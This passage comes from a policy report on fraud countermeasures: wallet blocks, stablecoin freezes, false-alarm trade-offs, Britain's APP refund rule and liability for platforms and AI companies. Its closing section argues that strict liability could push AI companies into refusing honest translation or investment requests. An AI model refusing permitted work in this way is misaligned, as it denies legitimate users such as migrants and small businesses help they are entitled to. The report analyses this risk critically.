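These measures are unlikely to be independent. A wallet block mostly stops drainers, while most of the money a freeze could catch comes from payment scams, so those two should overlap little. A model safeguard and a freeze could overlap more, since the same romance-baiting gang may both use ChatGPT and receive stablecoins.

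One measure can also make another work better. Suppose an AI company bans a gang and passes the crypto addresses in the gang's conversations to an issuer. If that raised the share frozen in time from 0.1 to 0.15, the freeze would save an extra $30,000, half as much as the safeguard saved directly. So a ban could be worthwhile even if the gang gets round it within a day.

Criminals may respond to a defence by switching methods. Better wallet warnings may push thieves towards stealing keys, and faster freezes may push launderers into ether. Adding up the savings from each defence, measured separately, would miss these shifts. Hitting several inputs at once might slow a gang more than hitting each in turn, because the gang would have to rebuild its website, accounts and payment route at the same time. That seems plausible, but none of these takedowns tested it.

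### What is hardest to replace

The table ranks what a fraud gang needs, from the hardest to replace to the easiest. Much of the order rests on judgement.

| What the gang loses | Likely time or cost to replace it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers and protected compounds | Months or longer | Judgement; nobody has published replacement times |
| Bank and exchange accounts that can take large sums | Days or weeks, and often the balance | Data for card merchants; judgement for crypto |
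| A laundering marketplace | Months at most for trade to recover | Data, but mainly from Huione and Tudou |
| A rented phishing or drainer service | Days to weeks | Data for phishing and booters; weaker for drainers, though Inferno did return |
| Advertising and social media accounts | Minutes, or longer if the platform checks identity | Mostly judgement |
| Access to a commercial AI model | Hours or days | Mostly judgement, from a few banned users who returned |
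| A domain | Hours and a few dollars | Data |
| A crypto address | Seconds, at no cost | Follows from how blockchains work |

The evidence is strongest for the things that are easiest to replace. Researchers can measure from outside how quickly a website returns, but they would need police or company records to learn how long a gang spent looking for a new exchange account. The order of some of the middle rows could easily be different. For instance, if exchanges checked identities badly, a new account might be easier to get than a good drainer.

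Criminals can also prepare replacements in advance. Some booter operators kept a stock of unused domains, and the online pharmacy 33Drugs had accounts at several banks, so closing one would not have stopped its sales. Huione held a stake in another marketplace as its backup. Investigators would do well to look for such backups before closing an account or seizing a server, so that they can take them at the same time.

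## What each intervention costs, and who pays

A business that could stop a fraud often loses nothing if the fraud goes ahead. A social network still gets paid for the scam advert, and an exchange still earns its fee. Stopping the fraud takes staff and software, and it may drive away honest customers. Honest customers are also harmed, because every detector sometimes flags them as criminals.

### False alarms

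Suppose that 1,000 of a million transactions are malicious. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the warnings are correct (990 out of 10,980). The detector rarely flags an honest transaction, but there are 999 honest transactions for every malicious one, so it still produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

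Real fraud can be even rarer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, found that scams recently took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant bank transfer system. If scams made up the same share of payments by number, this detector would raise about 115 correct warnings and 10,000 wrong ones per million payments, so about 1% of its warnings would be right.

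A user who has dismissed ten wrong warnings will probably attend less closely to the eleventh, even if it is correct. If half of users ignored the warnings, the detector would stop 495 thefts instead of 990. Many wallet owners in Qin and Duan's study would have signed a request they considered risky, so users' attention is already limited.

If the operator raises the threshold (the risk score needed for a warning), the detector warns fewer honest users but misses more thefts. All three rows below are invented, and the first repeats the example.

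| Threshold | Thefts caught | Honest transactions flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Medium | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| High | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If each theft costs £1,000 and every correct warning prevents one, moving from the low threshold to the medium one lets through another £90,000 of theft and spares 8,991 honest users a false alarm, or about £10 per user. The low threshold is therefore better if a false alarm costs the user less than £10, as a message on the screen might, and the medium one if it costs more, as an hour on the phone to a bank might.

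Raising the score threshold from medium to high costs about £334 for each honest user spared. That could be worthwhile if a false alarm means a frozen account. A company could use the same scores to trigger a message at a low score, a delay at a medium one and a freeze only at a high one.

A company's preferred threshold for acting on suspected fraud may not be the best one for everyone else. Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser but generally doesn't have to repay a dishonest one's victims, so it has a reason to set the threshold high. A bank that must refund victims, but owes nothing to customers whose payments it delays, has a reason to set it low.

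### What mistakes cost honest people

A wrongly refused request to an AI model is usually a small nuisance, because the user can reword it or try another service. Losing the whole account is worse, especially for someone who uses it for work. If Meta wrongly blocks the adverts of a small shop that depends on Facebook, the shop loses sales until Meta restores the adverts. A wrongly blocked website loses visitors too, and customers who see the browser's warning may think the business is a fraud.

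Delayed payments can make a customer miss a deadline or a price. Frontier Economics found that British banks' extra checks fell mainly on payments to crypto firms, international payments, suspected money mules and customers who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, so the checks have not driven people away in large numbers. But total use is a poor measure of the inconvenience because it includes delayed payments. Before the refund rule began, the regulator estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not estimate the actual cost.

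Wrongful freezes do the most damage, because an innocent owner can lose the use of money needed for rent or wages. A shopkeeper who sells to a money mule unknowingly receives stolen money, and a trace may then lead to the shop's account. This happened in Thailand in September 2025, when a campaign against mule accounts also froze the accounts of innocent shopkeepers and online sellers. Some shops stopped taking bank transfers and asked for cash. Freezing only the disputed sum would limit the harm.

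Ways to appeal also differ. A British bank customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body. In the EU, large platforms must give reasons for removing content and consider complaints about the removal. Someone whose stablecoins are frozen may have no account with the issuer, and may need to persuade the police or go to court. If only a few hundred dollars are frozen, a lawyer would cost more than that.

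### Who the law makes pay

Payment law usually distinguishes between unauthorised payments, which a thief makes, and authorised payments, which the customer makes. Victims of unauthorised payments have much stronger rights.

A Polish case described in the Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) shows how strong refund rights are in the EU. A woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards, but it has to prove gross negligence.

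This rule would not have helped the same woman if she had sent the money to a fake investment adviser herself. It also would not help most drainer victims, because they keep their own keys and have no bank to ask for a refund.

Several governments have gone further, in different ways:

| Rule | State in early December 2026 | Who pays | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's refund rule | In force since October 2024 | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | Not covered |
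| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | In force since December 2024 | The bank if it neglected its duties; if not, the phone company if it did; otherwise the victim | Not covered |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Passed in February 2025; applies to an industry once the government designates it | Banks, phone companies or platforms that break their duties | Exchanges are not among the first industries chosen |
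| EU Payment Services Regulation | Not yet law; final vote due on 14 December | The bank, if the scammer impersonated it; a platform that ignored a warning must then compensate the bank | Only some payments in stablecoins tied to one currency |
| US GENIUS Act | Passed in July 2025; takes effect by January 2027 | Nobody, but stablecoin issuers must be able to freeze tokens | Covers payment stablecoins |

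Singapore's framework covers phishing in which the victim gives away login details and the thief makes the payment. It excludes romance-baiting, where the victim sends the money. If the bank and the phone company have both met their duties, the phishing victim bears the whole loss. Australia's law covers more kinds of scam, but a victim gets compensation only if a business has broken its obligations.

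The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens under a lawful federal order. This would make it harder for an issuer to argue, as Circle did in Wisconsin, that it couldn't carry out an order. But the Wisconsin warrant came from a state, so the act might not have settled that dispute. The act also doesn't require issuers to refund scam victims.

In June 2026, Britain was still the only country that required refunds for fraud victims who sent the money themselves, Seers reported for Reuters.

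### Britain's refund rule

Authorised push payment (APP) fraud is the British term for deceiving someone into sending a bank transfer. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly careless, but neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist.

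The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing, even though they had given the scammer or money mule an account. They can now save money by checking new customers more carefully and stopping suspicious deposits.

The regulator had planned a refund limit of £415,000 but reduced it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full. The few victims whose losses exceed it may include some who have lost their life savings.

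Victims now get more of their money back. Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 65% of all APP losses after the rule, up from 54% before. For eligible claims alone, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher figure of 88% over the first 18 months, counting amounts above £85,000, which firms don't have to refund. The regulator's summary of the evaluation, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, gives 97%. The 65% figure is the best guide to a victim's chances because the other two leave out people whose claims did not qualify.

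A victim's chance of a refund also depends on the firm. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, although differences in record-keeping explain some of the variation. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others rejected none for that reason.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. But Seers reports figures from UK Finance, the banking trade association, showing that authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

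The two counts differ mainly because they use different dates. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date a firm closes the claim. Somebody who sent money to a fake investment in 2023 may not have claimed until 2025. For a fair comparison, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months.

UK Finance (2026) objects that this misses many romance and investment scams, which victims discover late. The objection matters here because romance-baiting combines the two. The £73 million fall is mostly evidence about scams that victims notice quickly, such as sales of goods that never arrive.

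Even for those scams, the improvement may not have lasted. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose by another 22% and cases by 25%, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which people tend to report soon, so late claims probably don't explain the whole rise in cases. Frontier Economics, whose data end in September 2025, also saw the number of scam payments rise again that spring and summer, though mostly for small sums.

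The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it worked is that the firms with the most to lose from paying half of each refund improved the most. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, no firm cut its rate by more than 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, so the rule may have had less effect than this comparison suggests.

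Firms also told Frontier Economics that the rule had caused or sped up many of their new controls. This and the pattern across firms make it likely that the rule prevented some fraud, though not necessarily £73 million a year.

### What it cost, and where the fraud went

Payment firms' total refunds hardly changed, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Whether the rule was worth it depends heavily on what else it caused:

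| Effect, in £ million a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses that Frontier Economics observed | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both** | **−4 to +8** |

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, partly through criminals' use of AI. It couldn't measure that growth. The table also leaves out the distress that victims avoided and the inconvenience to honest customers.

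Most firms' refund bills fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but one firm's rose by 2.6%. Some firms warned that they might stop serving customers who look risky. If they do, honest customers could lose their accounts because they resemble people who might be defrauded.

Criminals could have switched to international scams because the rule doesn't cover transfers abroad. Losses from these scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise, the switch offset about 53% of the £73 million the rule saved. The real share is probably lower, because other things also changed in those two years.

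Scam payments to crypto exchanges grew more, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. They were already rising from the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator settled the rule, so the rule can't have caused all of the growth. Many of these payments are also in the total that fell by £73 million, so subtracting them from it would count them twice.

The rule leaves a large gap because it generally excludes payments to crypto exchanges and payments between a customer's own accounts, which is how romance-baiting victims often pay. In those cases the bank doesn't have to refund the victim, even though it may have had the best chance to stop the fraud.

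### Would refunds make people careless?

One objection to refunds is that people will take more risks if somebody else covers the loss. So far there is little sign of this in Britain. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and the share has fallen recently.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and a refund can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. If awareness grows, the rule's effect on how careful people are will be tested.

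The objection is also weaker for romance fraud than for purchase fraud. Someone who expects a refund may buy a cheap phone from an unknown seller. It seems less likely that people would spend two months in a false romance because a bank might repay them, and a refund doesn't undo the humiliation.

False claims are another risk. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, though a few firms suspect more false claims than they can prove.

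### Should platforms pay?

Banks argue that they are paying for fraud that starts elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that refunds matter to victims but calls for the largest platforms to have the toughest fraud-prevention duties. UK Finance represents the companies that now pay, so it gains if others share the cost. But Which?, a consumer group with no such interest, also says that consumers are paying for the complacency of companies such as Meta.

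The economic argument is that a company will spend money to prevent fraud if the fraud would cost it more. Meta decided against announcing worldwide advertiser verification in 2025, when the cost was clear and victims bore most of the losses. If Meta had been required to cover some of those losses, verification would have been a better investment.

The EU reform would make platforms pay in limited circumstances. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee also approved it on 1 December. The main rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

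Banks would have to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as their bank (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). They would not have to refund someone deceived by a fake investment adviser or a supposed relative on WhatsApp. A platform that knew of the fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank that paid the refund (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). Platforms would also have to check that financial advertisers are authorised (BEUC, *More protection when making payments*).

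The bank can claim from the platform only after refunding a customer, so the platform may rarely be liable for investment scams, even though many begin with an advert. The platform also becomes liable only once somebody warns it, so scammers could use an advert to defraud people for days without the platform having to pay.

A platform that had to pay for every scam, even those it hadn't been warned about, would have a stronger reason to look for fraud, but also to remove any advert it doubted. Suppose an advert brings in $50 and the platform expects to owe $5,000 if it is a scam. The platform would lose money on average by running any advert with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and removing all of these could mean removing up to 99 honest adverts for each scam. Checking advertisers' identities first would cost less than removing so many adverts, but small businesses would have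 to hand over documents that thieves could steal.

Making a messaging company liable for scams in encrypted chats gives it a reason to weaken the encryption or scan messages on users' phones, and nearly all of the messages it checked would be innocent. A law could instead make the company responsible for acting on what it can see without reading messages, such as complaints and accounts created in bulk.

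Sharing liability among more companies can also weaken each one's incentive to prevent scams. Under Britain's rule, a £10,000 refund costs each of the two payment firms £5,000. If a platform paid a third, each firm would pay only about £3,333. Singapore avoids this by making the first company at fault pay the whole loss, though victims get nothing when no company is at fault.

Britain may soon change its own rule. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) promises a formal consultation in December 2026.

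### Should AI companies pay?

None of the five laws specifically makes an AI company pay when a scammer uses its model. The argument for such a rule resembles the argument for making platforms pay. OpenAI can see when a scam worker asks for help pressing a victim to pay, and it bears little of the victim's loss. A company that owed compensation might hire more investigators and close scam accounts sooner.

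Deciding what an AI company owes would be much harder than deciding what a bank owes. A bank handles a payment of a known size from a known victim, whereas a scammer may use ChatGPT to translate a few messages out of thousands. The victim might have paid without those translations, so a court would struggle to work out how much they contributed to the loss. If another company's model made the scammer's photographs, the court would also have to divide the blame between the two companies.

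Strict liability would also encourage AI companies to refuse honest requests. Most people who ask for a friendly message in another language have an honest reason, but a company earns very little from each request, so it could protect itself by refusing to write messages to strangers or anything about investments. Those refusals would harm migrants and small businesses far more than gangs that can download a model. The company might also store and examine more private conversations to prove that it had looked for fraud.

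A narrower rule could follow the EU's approach to platforms and make an AI company pay only if it kept serving an account after receiving good evidence of fraud. The company would not have to judge every friendly message. But victims rarely know which model a scammer used, so the evidence would usually have to come from police, platforms or other AI companies. AI companies that shared their findings would then create legal risks for their competitors, and some might become less willing to receive such warnings unless the law required them to accept reports.
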